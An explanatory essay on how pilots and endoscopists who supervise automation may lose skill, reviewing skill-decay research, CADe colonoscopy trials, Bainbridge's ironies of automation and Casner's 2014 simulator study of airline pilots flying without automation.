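# Loss of expertise among pilots and clinicians who supervise automation

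## What pilots and endoscopists hand over to machines

On an airliner, automatic systems steer the aircraft and track its position. Some endoscopists, the doctors who perform colonoscopies, now work with software that analyses the camera image and marks growths that could turn into cancer. Pilots and endoscopists remain responsible for noticing and correcting the machine's errors, so it matters whether they can still recognise them.

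People who supervise a task practise it less than people who perform it, and skills can weaken without practice, which is known as skill decay. Two studies dominate the discussion. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested airline pilots in a simulator without their automation and found their hand-flying mostly intact but their navigation and fault-finding weaker. A 2025 Polish study, which Sánchez (2026) reviews in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found that when doctors worked without AI, the share of colonoscopies in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI came into routine use. The meaning of each result depends on which parts of the job were automated, and these are very different for pilots and endoscopists.

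### The cockpit

Flying on instruments takes hand-eye skills (scanning the instruments and moving the controls) and cognitive skills (tracking the aircraft's position, deciding what comes next, and recognising and diagnosing failures). Casner and colleagues describe the modern airliner as automating much of both.

The autopilot moves the flight controls, and the autothrottle sets the engine thrust. The flight director calculates which control inputs will bring the aircraft to the right heading, altitude or speed, and displays them as commands to the pilot. Pilots can leave the flight director on and switch the autopilot off, so that they move the controls themselves but follow the computer's instructions. When the autopilot is on, they can use the same instructions to monitor it, according to a definition in the Federal Register (1997), the US government's official journal. In raw-data flying,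 the flight director and autopilot are both off, and pilots read speed, altitude and heading from the basic instruments and decide for themselves how to move the controls.

Pilots hand navigation over to the flight management computer. Before departure, the crew enters the whole route as a series of waypoints with courses, altitudes and speeds. The computer then calculates bearing, distance, time and fuel, tracks the aircraft's position, detects its arrival at each waypoint, resets the navigation equipment and directs the aircraft to the next one. Pilots who navigate the older way, from one radio beacon to another, have to follow the flight closely because they must reset the equipment themselves at every waypoint. Casner and colleagues call navigation with the computer a "once-and-done" programming exercise.

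The engine indicating and crew alerting system monitors the aircraft's equipment for faults. When it detects one, it identifies the failure and, for many types of failure, recommends what to do.

Crews still have to check all of this. When the flight management computer calculates a new point to begin the descent, the pilots should back it up with a rough calculation of their own. When it takes up a new course, they should check it against a chart. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Flightpath Management* (2022), which is non-binding guidance for airlines, goes further and recommends that each pilot be fully aware of where the aircraft is going and where it ought to be going, and fully capable of flying it there by hand. While the autopilot is on, pilots should stay involved by "mentally flying the aircraft", monitor the instruments as if they had the controls, and check which autopilot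 mode is active after every change they select. They should also carry out reasonableness checks, asking whether a figure going into or coming out of a computer makes sense given everything else they know.

In one FAA example, a pilot changes a setting in the flight management system and expects a level turn to the right at constant speed. Instead, the aircraft starts to roll left, the power increases and the nose comes up. The pilot disconnects the autopilot and autothrottle and returns to the intended path by hand. No alarm has sounded. The pilot notices the error because they pictured the right turn beforehand, and can correct it because they can still fly the aircraft. In *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (Inside Science, 2014), Casner described the mental picture that pilots need when everything is off: "You have to build that picture, rely on it, and update it."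 When everything is on, a map display supplies much of that picture, and pilots can choose whether to build their own as well.

### Colonoscopy and the adenoma detection rate

A colonoscopy is an examination of the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The endoscopist first pushes the tube to the caecum, the pouch at the far end of the bowel, and confirms its position by finding the valve from the small intestine and the opening of the appendix. The endoscopist then searches the bowel carefully while withdrawing the tube. Guidelines recommend spending at least six minutes on this withdrawal, according to Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*. They add that technique also matters, because folds in the bowel wall create blind spots and an unsteady or hurried withdrawal leaves stretches unseen.

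Endoscopists are mainly looking for adenomas, growths in the bowel lining that are not cancer but can become cancer. The change typically takes five to ten years, so a doctor has time to remove the growth through the endoscope and prevent the cancer. Zhang and colleagues put the share of adenomas that doctors miss at 10% to 20%, while another 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection*, puts it at 20% to 26%. Doctors miss some adenomas because a fold or poor bowel preparation hides them, and others even though they are fully visible on the screen.

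Bowel cancers after colonoscopy are too rare to be a practical measure of how well an endoscopist protects patients. They occur about once every 1,000 patient-years, so even a busy doctor would wait a long time for a meaningful figure. The adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, is available at once. A US task force proposed it as a quality measure in 2002, when, as Douglas Rex recalls in The Hospitalist's *ADR improvement is possible*, evidence was emerging that colonoscopists differed greatly in how many adenomas they found and how much cancer they prevented.

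A doctor's adenoma detection rate (ADR) is strongly linked to patients' later risk of cancer. *Adenoma detection rate and risk of colorectal cancer and death* (Corley et al., 2014) identified 712 interval cancers, which are cancers that appear between one colonoscopy and the next one due. Patients of doctors in the lowest fifth of detection rates had 9.8 interval cancers per 10,000 person-years, compared with 4.8 for patients of doctors in the highest fifth. Each additional percentage point of ADR was associated with a 3% lower risk of cancer. If the effect compounds, ten additional points would be associated with a risk about a quarter lower.

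Doctors who find more adenomas may also be better in other ways, such as removing growths completely, so a comparison between doctors cannot prove that detection itself prevents cancer. *Increased Rate of Adenoma Detection Associates With Reduced Risk of Colorectal Cancer*, a Polish study, gives stronger evidence because it followed changes in endoscopists' adenoma detection rates (ADRs) over time. It covered 146,860 patients with a median follow-up of six years, according to NEJM's *The first study to directly link improvement in the adenoma detection rate*. When an endoscopist's ADR rose into the programme's top fifth (above 24.56%), patients had about a quarter of the interval-cancer risk of those whose endoscopist had not improved. The result is observational, and an endoscopist who works at finding more adenomas probably improves at other things too, but it does show that a rising ADR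 is linked to lower risk for patients. The ADR is still a crude measure, since one tiny adenoma counts for as much as five large ones.

### What computer-aided detection adds

Computer-aided detection (CADe) is AI that marks suspected polyps on the live colonoscopy image. Polyps are growths on the bowel lining, and adenomas are one kind. As the endoscopist withdraws the tube, the software typically draws a frame around anything that resembles a polyp. The endoscopist then looks more closely and decides whether it is real and whether to remove it. Reviewers often describe the system as a second observer, which is fair, but it does not steer the tube or look behind folds, so it can help only with adenomas that the endoscopist has already brought onto the screen. The absence of a frame also does not guarantee that the bowel wall is clear.

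In randomised trials, CADe raises the ADR while it is switched on. The largest commonly cited effect comes from an early trial of 685 patients by Repici and colleagues. Sánchez reports that the ADR in that trial was 54.8% with CADe and 40.4% without. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials by Soleymanjahi and colleagues, which found a smaller increase, from 36.7% to 44.7%. In the trials where each patient had two colonoscopies in succession, so that the second could reveal what the first had overlooked, CADe reduced the share of adenomas missed from 35.3% to 16.1%.

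If Corley's relation held here, an eight-percentage-point rise in the ADR would cut the risk of later cancer by about a fifth. There are reasons to doubt that it holds in full. Most of the extra adenomas are small, and the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that detection of advanced growths, the ones nearest to cancer, rose only from 11.5% to 12.7%. In *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy*, Downes, Dadswell and colleagues (2026) looked for trial data on interval cancer or deaths and found none. The American Gastroenterological Association, in *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy*, accepts that the software improves the ADR but makes no recommendation for or against it, because the evidence on cancer itself is so uncertain.

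Studies closer to everyday work often find a smaller benefit from CADe. Some of these are randomised trials. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* reports one from seven hospitals in Europe and Canada, where the ADR was 38.4% with CADe and 37.7% without. In *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, ten examiners with more than ten years' experience treated 914 patients, and the ADR was 34.5% with CADe and 32.9% without. Neither difference was statistically significant. Harsh Patel and colleagues pooled eight non-randomised studies with 9,782 patients, in an analysis covered by MDedge, a medical news site. They found an ADR of 44% with CADe and 38% without, but results varied so much between studies that the data are also compatible with no effect. By contrast, *A retrospective cohort study evaluating the impact of computer-aided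 detection* describes a rural US centre with three endoscopists where the ADR rose from 30.1% to 35.8% after the software arrived, though one of the three accounted for much of the gain.

It is not settled why the results differ. One suggestion is that good endoscopists have little left to gain. This fits the results of *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026). In hospitals with high detection rates, the study could show only that CADe was no worse than ordinary colonoscopy, with a significant increase confined to one exploratory subgroup. Other results fit the suggestion badly. The hospitals and private practices just mentioned started from roughly the same ADR as the pooled trials, and in a Danish trial that Zhang and colleagues describe, the experts gained from CADe and the less experienced doctors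 did not. Patel and colleagues suggest instead that endoscopists in a trial may feel some pressure to show that the new tool works, because they know which patients are getting it. Downes and colleagues have a similar concern, since none of the trials they reviewed was blinded. The safest reading is that CADe probably helps while it is on, but that the benefit varies a lot from place to place and may be well below eight points in ordinary practice.

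### Bainbridge's argument

The idea that such help might weaken the people who receive it goes back to industrial control rooms. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about process plants, with some examples from flight decks. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, started from an oddity in how engineers thought about operators. A designer who considers the operator unreliable automates as much of the job as possible, but leaves the operator to do whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. That usually includes watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong. Her argument against this arrangement has four premises.

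1. Automation removes practice. An operator who used to control the process now mostly watches it.
2. Unpractised skill fades. A formerly experienced operator may, after a long spell of monitoring, have become an inexperienced one.
3. The overseer needs that skill when the machine fails, both to steady the process by hand and to work out what has gone wrong.
4. Failures are rare and hard. They come seldom enough to give no useful practice, and they call for unusual actions when they do come.

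Together these imply that automation leaves people least prepared when it most depends on them. Bainbridge inferred that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training.

She argued that operators who rarely control a plant by hand lose their skill at judging how much to adjust it and when. An experienced operator moves the output smoothly to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. The operator then also has trouble telling whether the swings come from the fault or from their own corrections. Unused knowledge becomes harder to recall as well, because people retrieve quickly only what they use often; she compared it to a school subject that one passed an exam in and has not thought about since. She added that operators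 who control a process keep track of its current state, and that this awareness takes time to build. Some used to come into the control room a quarter or half an hour before their shift to acquire it, which someone who must take over in a hurry cannot do.

The first three premises are empirical claims, and any one could be false while the others are true. The first could be false because automation may not remove much practice. Many airlines let pilots switch systems off to stay in practice, and a pilot who does the FAA's mental flying rehearses at least the cognitive part of the job. CADe in principle removes even less, since the endoscopist still steers, looks and removes polyps in every examination, and at most loses some of the effort of searching. The second premise may hold for some skills and not others, as the difference between hand-flying and navigation among Casner's pilots suggests.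 The third fails wherever an overseer can catch an error without being able to do the machine's work. Comparing two altimeters takes a glance, and the FAA wants reasonableness checks to be easy to perform. Skill may also not be enough for oversight. Bainbridge thought that when a computer decides faster than a person can, and on more information, no operator, however skilled, could verify its decisions as it made them, and could judge only whether the results looked acceptable.

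The fourth premise, which describes the machine and its work, fits the cockpit much better than the endoscopy room. Autopilot failures are rare, and the FAA accepts that no training can cover all of them. CADe has no equivalent of a sudden emergency in flight. In the two-colonoscopy trials, the first examination still missed about 16% of adenomas with the software running, some because they never came into view and others, presumably, because neither the software nor the doctor picked them out. Such misses are common, and the endoscopist gets no signal to take over and usually doesn't find out about them afterwards. The skill at stake is therefore ordinary searching, which every examination requires.

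There are three possible harms: deskilling, never-skilling and automation bias. Deskilling is the loss of skill in people whose task a machine has partly or wholly taken over. It shows in their unaided performance, meaning how well they do the task with the machine switched off. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because the learner had the machine's help from the start. Bainbridge anticipated this when she wrote that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, and that nobody could expect the next generation to have those skills. Automation bias is accepting a machine's output, or its silence, when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. It can occur without any loss of skill. A pilot who could fly the whole route by hand may still follow a faulty altimeter without checking the one beside it.

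## Skill decay: what is forgotten without practice

Psychologists have studied skill decay, the subject of Bainbridge's second premise, since the early twentieth century. In the usual experiment, researchers train people on a task, test them when training ends, and test them again after a set period without practice. How much people lose depends mainly on the length of the gap, how well they learned the skill, and the type of task.

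People rarely lose a skill completely when they stop practising it. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) describes an experimenter who learned to type over five months of daily practice, then tested himself or herself after 25 years without typing and again at the 50-year mark, when over 80. In early studies like this one, people performed worse than when they had stopped but relearned the skill faster than they had first learned it. *Degradation of Learned Skills* (Gardlin and Sitterley, 1972), a review for NASA summarised in *The Doing* (Gawron, 2019), found that people typically regained their old level in fewer than half the original number of training trials.

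### Instrument flying after four months away

In the classic experiment on pilots, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) gave one group five training trials in instrument flying and another group ten, then tested both after 120 days without flying. According to Casner and colleagues, the hand-eye skills held up surprisingly well if the pilots had learned them well to begin with. Cognitive skills, including recalling the steps of a procedure, deteriorated significantly. Gawron notes that the worst affected skills included emergency procedures, which a supervising pilot needs when the automation fails.

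The ten-trial group always outperformed the five-trial group. It needed more trials to regain its own, higher standard, but not more relative to the number of trials in its original training. Mengelkoch and colleagues advised regulators that hand-eye skills need thorough initial training and then occasional practice, while cognitive skills need more frequent practice however well a pilot first learned them.

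Sitterley and Berge studied skill loss in 1972 using simulated spacecraft launches. Continuous control of the vehicle declined only moderately over about the first three months without practice. Performance on procedures was much worse after one month and fell sharply again after four months.

One likely reason for the difference is repetition. Someone steering an aircraft makes the same kind of small correction hundreds of times in a session, but goes through each step of a checklist once. Repetition also complicates the evidence because, as Tatel points out, people may relearn a continuous task during the test meant to measure how much they have forgotten. Prophet, who reviewed the research on flying skills in 1976, doubted that control tasks and procedures differ fundamentally after accounting for how well organised the task is. If Prophet is right, pilots forget procedures partly because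 many are arbitrary sequences, and they should remember a procedure longer if its steps follow logically from one another.

It is also uncertain how far extra training protects a skill. Prophet concluded that people's skill level after a break depends above all on their level before it, but that the amount they lose depends mostly on the length of the break. Extra training would then raise the starting level without slowing the decline. The results of other experiments that Gawron describes conflict. In simulated space missions, people with 60 training trials lost twice as much skill as people with 120. In a tracking task, people who had practised for eight hours were no better after two years than people who had practised for one hour.

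### How large the losses are

Arthur and colleagues (1998) produced the best-known meta-analysis of skill retention, which pooled results from 53 articles. They expressed each loss in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores are spread. A loss of one standard deviation would take someone from the middle of the group to about the 16th percentile of the scores that the group achieved at the end of training. Tatel tabulates their results by length of gap:

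| Time without practice | Number of results | Average change (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | +0.02 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | −1.27 |

Losses were generally larger after longer gaps, but they did not grow steadily. The average loss in the first week is about the same as the loss between six months and a year. Each row covers different experiments on different tasks, so the table does not show how one person forgets over time. Half of the results come from gaps of one to seven days, and only three from gaps of more than a year.

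Arthur and colleagues also compared types of task. People lost 0.75 standard deviations on physical tasks and 1.15 on cognitive ones, which is consistent with the instrument-flying experiment. They lost more when researchers scored accuracy (1.02) than when they scored speed (0.33). Contrary to the usual pattern, continuous tasks such as tracking a target declined more (1.04) than tasks with a fixed sequence and a clear end (0.71). Arthur and colleagues attributed this to the mix of studies, since most of the continuous tasks were also cognitive. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a later meta-analysis, found the usual pattern, with greater decay in fixed-sequence tasks. Like the earlier analysis, it found greater decay in tasks with heavier cognitive demands.

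Tatel repeated the 1998 analysis on research from the same period, but included only skills that involve movement, leaving out tasks such as memorising nonsense syllables. Accuracy fell by only 0.13 standard deviations in the first week, compared with 1.01 in the original analysis. After more than a year the loss was 2.51, based on only seven results. Much of the large early loss in the table therefore probably comes from memorised material. Skills that involve movement seem to decline little over short gaps but substantially over long ones.

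*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), the journal version of Tatel's wider analysis, draws on 1,344 results from 457 reports. "Procedural" here means any learned action with a physical component, so it covers both steering and working through a checklist. Accuracy falls by about 0.08 standard deviations for each month without use, and speed by about 0.06. People lose half of the accuracy they gained in training after roughly six and a half months, and half of the speed after 13 months. These averages come from people who learned a skill in a study or a course, and Tatel notes that most trainees stop well before a skill becomes automatic. An airline captain with thousands of hours starts from a very different level, so the half-year figure is a poor guide to how quickly captains forget.

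### Rules on recent flying

US rules on how recently a pilot must have flown fit this research. Casner and colleagues reported in 2014 that pilots could go almost two years without flying and still fly without passengers under visual flight rules, which apply when the weather is clear enough to steer by looking outside. The limit was six months for instrument flight rules, which demand more cognitive work. Casner and colleagues think the early retention studies influenced this difference. Regulators could have good reason to set a stricter limit for instrument flying even if pilots forgot both kinds equally fast, because a pilot in cloud has fewer ways to notice a mistake.

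A pilot who exceeds the limits keeps the certificate and can return to flying after further instruction. AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, describes a member who did so after 17 years. He needed 8.4 hours with an instructor before he could act as pilot in command again, and another 5.3 hours to regain his instrument privileges. This single case is consistent with the finding that people relearn quickly.

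### Airline pilots after one or two years away

Most of the research on retention used students, military trainees or private pilots. *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a Honeywell study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, tested 24 pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 or Boeing 737. Eight met the airline requirement for recent experience, eight had last flown one of these aircraft 6 to 12 months earlier, and eight 12 to 24 months earlier. They flew a simulated trip from Phoenix to Los Angeles, divided into seven scenarios. The researchers analysed what the pilots said during the flight, along with video and simulator data. Eleven of the 16 lapsed pilots returned five months later for a second test.

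Pilots' knowledge of the automation seemed to fade most, both what the flight management system does and how it interacts with the autopilot, flight director and autothrottle. Knowledge of basic flight controls and engines lasted better, and pilots still remembered the terrain around Phoenix and the flow of traffic at Los Angeles. Gathering information, combining it and making rough estimates appeared more vulnerable to decay than predicting, planning and communicating. Pilots who had been away for 12 to 24 months did the first three slightly less often and seemed overloaded during the busier parts of the flight, although their workload ratings did not differ significantly from the other pilots'.

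Time away did not explain all of the gaps. Half of the 24 pilots had difficulty programming and verifying a hold, a racetrack-shaped circuit that an aircraft flies while it waits for clearance to continue. Pilots also differed a lot in planning and prediction. Neither finding was related to how long they had been away. Lubold and colleagues suggest that changes in technology and procedures may contribute, and that a pilot who always does a task the same way may come to do it automatically and stop exercising the underlying skill.

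Nobody tested these pilots before their break, so some who struggled with the hold may never have been good at it. Each group also had only four pilots per aircraft type, so individual differences could easily hide an effect of absence or look like one. The study is better evidence about which kinds of knowledge are fragile than about how quickly pilots lose them.

### Stopping work, sharing it and switching between the two

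A person can go without practice in at least three ways. Mengelkoch's pilots stopped flying altogether. Airline pilots keep working while a machine does part of the task, such as navigation. Some endoscopists alternate between examinations with and without computer-aided detection (CADe).

Most research on skill decay is about people who stopped using a skill altogether, partly by design. Arthur and colleagues, for example, excluded any study without an identifiable period of non-use. Airline pilots have no such period, since they fly every week and still practice part of the job. Casner and colleagues therefore treated the 1971 result as a hypothesis to test in automated cockpits.

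This difference could make the loss of skill less serious or more so. Partial practice should slow the loss, and pilots who use the automation every day are practising the knowledge of it that Lubold's absent pilots seemed to lose. But someone returning after a year away knows that they are out of practice, and the recency rules may require them to retrain. A pilot who flies every week with the computer navigating stays within those limits and gets no such warning. That pilot may also forget different skills, the ones needed to fly without the automation.

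Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, studied accountants who had relied on software for part of their job. Their employer, a Finnish IT services company with almost 1,000 staff, had used a specialised program for more than a decade to manage its fixed assets, such as machines and buildings. Accountants spread the cost of these assets over several years as depreciation. In Finland, the depreciation in a company's accounts can differ from the amount it reports for tax, and the two sets of figures diverge unless someone adjusts for the difference. The program calculated both and filled in the tax forms. It also included explanations of its logic, but the accountants rarely read them because they trusted the results.

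In 2015 the company switched to a general accounting system that left much of this work to be done by hand. The accountants found it hard to specify what the new system should include because they did not know everything the old one had been doing. One function that the company left out as a "luxury feature" turned out to allocate depreciation differences to the assets. Nobody noticed the mistake until the balance sheet did not add up, by which time the allocations had not been made for a year or more. On several occasions the accountants also did not know how to calculate or report depreciation.

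They recovered by studying the regulations, copying the old program's tax form into a spreadsheet and checking their new calculations against the program's historical data. They also wrote manuals together, took courses and bought advice from the old program's supplier.

This looks like deskilling, and it went unnoticed for as long as the software worked. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), a later case study, an accountant who had lost skill said that with automation "you don't really start to contemplate the deep origin of things". But the evidence from the 2018 study is weak. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues interviewed 16 people, but only three of them had used both systems, and nobody had measured their skill before, during or after the automated decade. One of the three had never managed fixed assets without the program, so she had no earlier skill to lose and is a case of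 never-skilling. The missed allocations also don't prove that anyone had forgotten how to make them. An accountant could have known how to make them without realising that the new system no longer did so automatically.

There is less direct evidence about people who alternate between aided and unaided work, and the nearest comes from people who practise only occasionally. In Tatel's analysis, accuracy declined more slowly when people had some opportunity to perform the skill during the gap, but speed did not clearly benefit. Occasional practice may still not maintain a professional standard. In a 1967 study that Gawron describes, Caines and Dainoff compared military pilots who flew only to maintain proficiency with pilots who had regular flying duties. The proficiency flyers had more deficiencies, especially in tasks that involved processing a lot of information while handling the controls.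 Those who had flown this way for at least two years did worse than those who had done so for less time.

Even these pilots alternated between flying and other work, with no machine taking over part of the task. An endoscopist who regularly works without CADe gets practice from every unaided examination, so disuse alone should cause little decay. If unaided performance fell anyway, the endoscopist might be doing too few unaided examinations, or might be carrying over habits from working with the software.

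## Casner's 2014 test of airline pilots without their automation

Casner and colleagues tested whether working airline pilots, like the pilots in the 1971 experiment, keep their hand-eye skills longer than their cognitive skills. They expected pilots who kept checking the flight management computer's work to retain their navigation and fault-finding skills, and those who entered the route and stopped thinking about it to lose them.

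### The pilots and the simulator

Sixteen pilots volunteered for paid sessions at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. All flew the Boeing 747-400 for US airlines, seven as captains and nine as first officers. They averaged 17,844 flying hours, including 623 in the past year. They had spent 73% of their flying time in aircraft with a flight management computer and 89% in aircraft with a flight director.

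Casner and Schooler (2015) explain in *Vigilance impossible*, a second paper from the same sessions, that the researchers decided in advance to test 16 pilots as a compromise between statistical power and the high cost of each session. John Hansman, then director of MIT's International Center for Air Transportation, told Inside Science that 16 was a reasonable number for this kind of experiment.

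Each pilot did all the flying, and another working 747-400 pilot, the same one every time, acted as copilot. The copilot carried out any task the pilot delegated but, unlike a copilot on a real flight, did not point out problems or suggest solutions. The results therefore describe individual pilots, not crews. The flights took place around Memphis, where most of the pilots had never flown.

To test hand-eye skills, the researchers had pilots fly with three levels of automation: full autopilot, hand-flying with the flight director and autothrottle on, and raw-data flying, in which pilots also set the thrust themselves. The route stayed in the flight management computer at every level, so pilots did not have to work out where to go.

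The pilots flew an arrival (the descent towards the airport), an approach (lining up with the runway and descending to it) and a missed approach (giving up the landing and climbing away). To save time, they used the autopilot only on the arrival.

The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or went so far off course that the course needle reached the end of its scale. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked what the pilot was thinking about. Pilots could answer that it was the task at hand, something else about the flight (such as planning ahead), or something unrelated to the flight, such as dinner or a holiday. Psychologists call this last kind of thought task-unrelated thought, or mind wandering.

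### Flying by hand

All 16 pilots reported considerable practice in raw-data flying during their early training. Only two of them (13%) still practised it at least sometimes. Eleven (69%) at least sometimes flew by hand with the flight director on. The table gives the number of targets that the pilots missed, as listed in the results table of Casner and colleagues:

| Phase and target | Autopilot | Flight director | Raw data |
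|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival: course | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Arrival: speed | 4 of 48 | 11 of 48 | 7 of 48 |
| Arrival: altitude | 1 of 48 | 5 of 48 | 5 of 48 |
| Approach: alignment and descent path | not flown | 0 of 32 | 3 of 32 |
| Approach: speed | not flown | 0 of 48 | 3 of 48 |
| Approach: altitude | not flown | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Missed approach: course | not flown | 1 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
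| Missed approach: speed | not flown | 2 of 32 | 12 of 32 |
| Missed approach: altitude | not flown | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

Pilots rarely went off course. On the approach, they made no errors when they used the flight director and few when they flew on raw data. The few who drifted off the radio beams that lead to the runway noticed quickly and broke off the landing.

The pilots had more trouble with speed. On the arrival they missed 8% of speed targets with the autopilot, 23% with the flight director and 15% on raw data, although the differences were not statistically significant. The raw-data errors were larger, averaging 42 knots compared with 15 knots with the flight director. Casner and colleagues suspect a problem with the autothrottle, or with pilots' understanding of it, when the autopilot is off. This could explain the errors with the flight director but not those on raw data, because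 pilots set the thrust themselves on the raw-data flights.

Speed errors on the missed approach differed significantly between flying with the flight director and flying on raw data, but the paper is inconsistent about which produced more. In its table, pilots missed 6% of speed targets with the flight director and 38% on raw data. Its text says they made more speed errors with the flight director, which would reverse those figures. The reported odds ratio of 9 fits either version.

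The table seems more likely to be correct than the text, because it would be odd for pilots to do much worse with more help. Casner and colleagues also comment that this busy phase may have overwhelmed pilots' scanning and control skills, and pilots have more scanning to do without the flight director. If the table is correct, pilots missed more than a third of their speed targets when they flew the busiest phase on raw data, which fits poorly with the conclusion that their hand-eye skills were "largely intact".

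Casner and colleagues describe the weakness they found as "rustiness", with few errors that would matter in operation. This is fair for the arrival and approach. But a non-significant difference among 16 pilots is weak evidence that no difference exists, and a pilot could have become noticeably less precise and still be within the 300-foot tolerance. *Flying the Needles* (2016) examined raw-data flying in 126 airline pilots.

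### Navigating by radio beacon

For the navigation test, pilots flew an arrival, approach and missed approach without the flight management computer, using an older system of radio beacons called VORs. All 16 had trained with VORs early in their careers, but none still practised using them without a computer-generated course to refer to.

Operating the equipment was not the problem. Fifteen pilots tuned the beacon correctly, 15 reached it, and all 16 met their speed targets. Most of the errors came when the procedure called for a change:

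- Four pilots read a lower altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then did not descend. Between them they missed five of the group's 32 altitude targets, by an average of 4,686 feet.
- Four pilots (25%) did not set the final approach course printed on the chart.
- Seven pilots (44%) misjudged the missed approach point, where a crew that still cannot see the runway must climb away.
- Three pilots (19%) went below the minimum altitude for the approach.
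- Six pilots (38%) did not fly the published heading after the missed approach.

Only one of the 16 completed the whole sequence without any of these errors.

Four of the seven pilots who misjudged the missed approach point were the four who had not set the approach course, and they passed at least two nautical miles east of the point. The other three announced the point at least three nautical miles too early or too late. The 44% figure is therefore partly a result of the earlier failure to set the course.

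Casner and colleagues conclude that the pilots had not forgotten how to use VORs. The more serious errors occurred when pilots failed to look back at the chart, work out where they were and decide what had to happen next. This differs a little from the 1971 experiment, where pilots forgot the steps of procedures. The Memphis pilots had the steps printed in front of them, and some had just read them aloud, but they struggled to keep up with the flight without the computer's help.

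### Three hidden instrument failures

The researchers also disabled the cockpit's automatic fault warnings without telling the pilots, then introduced three faults. The pilot's altimeter lagged behind the true altitude, and the pilot's heading indicator gave a skewed reading, but other altimeters and heading indicators in the cockpit still worked. The third fault was a blocked pitot-static system, which supplies the air pressure readings that the airspeed indicators depend on, so every airspeed indication in the cockpit was wrong.

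A pilot facing such a fault has to notice it, check other instruments, work out what has failed and keep the aircraft safe in the meantime. The number of pilots, out of 16, who did each of these was:

| What the pilot did | Altimeter | Heading indicator | Airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Visibly checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Diagnosed the fault | 13 | 9 | 15 |
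| Left the assigned altitude or heading, or came close to a stall | 12 | 6 | 15 |

Almost every pilot noticed every fault, but their responses were much less reliable. In the altimeter failure, all five pilots who did not visibly check the other altimeters left their assigned altitude, as did seven of the 11 who did check. Thirteen of the 16 pilots diagnosed the fault and 12 left their altitude, so at least nine did both. Some may have diagnosed the fault only after the deviation set off the altitude alert.

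These 12 pilots disregarded the flight director and followed the faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. They were not relying too much on the flight director, whose commands could have helped them see that the altimeter was wrong.

The heading fault was the hardest to diagnose, with only nine pilots (56%) succeeding. The researchers counted a check when a pilot mentioned another instrument or turned towards the far side of the cockpit, so they could have missed quick glances. This may explain why more pilots diagnosed the altimeter fault than visibly checked for it.

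Checking was less useful for the airspeed fault, because there was no correct airspeed reading to find. Fifteen pilots diagnosed the fault, but 15 also followed the false reading until the stick shaker went off. This device vibrates the control column to warn that the aircraft is close to a stall, in which the wings lose lift. At the first warning, 14 pilots lowered the nose but only five added thrust. Half the group had no more than two warnings before resolving the problem, and the other half had between four and 13. Casner and colleagues conclude that at least half of the pilots had trouble making sense of the readings or responding to the warning.

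This may be the study's most important result for people who supervise automation, because noticing that a reading looks wrong is of little use if they keep following it. The high rate of noticing may also overstate how often pilots would notice on a real flight, since pilots in a simulator know that someone is assessing them and probably expect something to go wrong.

Seven of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's recurrent training, but they did no better than the others on any of the three faults. Casner and colleagues suggest that this training may cover a few familiar failures without teaching pilots a general way to investigate unfamiliar ones.

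### What the pilots were thinking about

Pilots' minds wandered more when the automation did more. In the hand-eye tests, they reported thinking about something unrelated to the task 20% of the time with the autopilot on, 11.7% when following the flight director and 6.9% when flying on raw instrument data. In the navigation tests, the figure was 20% with the flight management computer and 5% without it. Pilots evidently paid more attention when navigating without the computer, but most still made errors.

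Task-unrelated thought, or mind wandering, was significantly correlated with errors in navigation but not with errors in the hand-eye tests. The correlation with navigation errors was r = .56. Squaring this shows that about 31% of the variation in those errors was associated with differences in mind wandering. For the airspeed fault, mind wandering had a correlation of .76 with the number of stall warnings, or about 58% of the variation. The researchers did not ask about pilots' thoughts during the faults, so this second correlation uses each pilot's reports from the whole session.

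Casner and colleagues suggest that the pilots who did worse had fallen out of the habit of following the flight while the automation was on, and that their skills had weakened from disuse. The correlations are consistent with this, but they would also appear if some people are more distractible than others, with or without automation. A distractible pilot might lose track of the flight during the test even if their skills had not faded.

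#### What 16 pilots can support

Estimates from so few people are very imprecise. By the standard calculation, the 95% confidence interval for the navigation correlation is about .09 to .83, so mind wandering could be associated with 1% to 68% of the variance in errors. The interval for the airspeed correlation is about .42 to .91. In *At what sample size do correlations stabilize?*, Schönbrodt and Perugini (2013) concluded from simulations that a stable estimate typically needs about 250 people.

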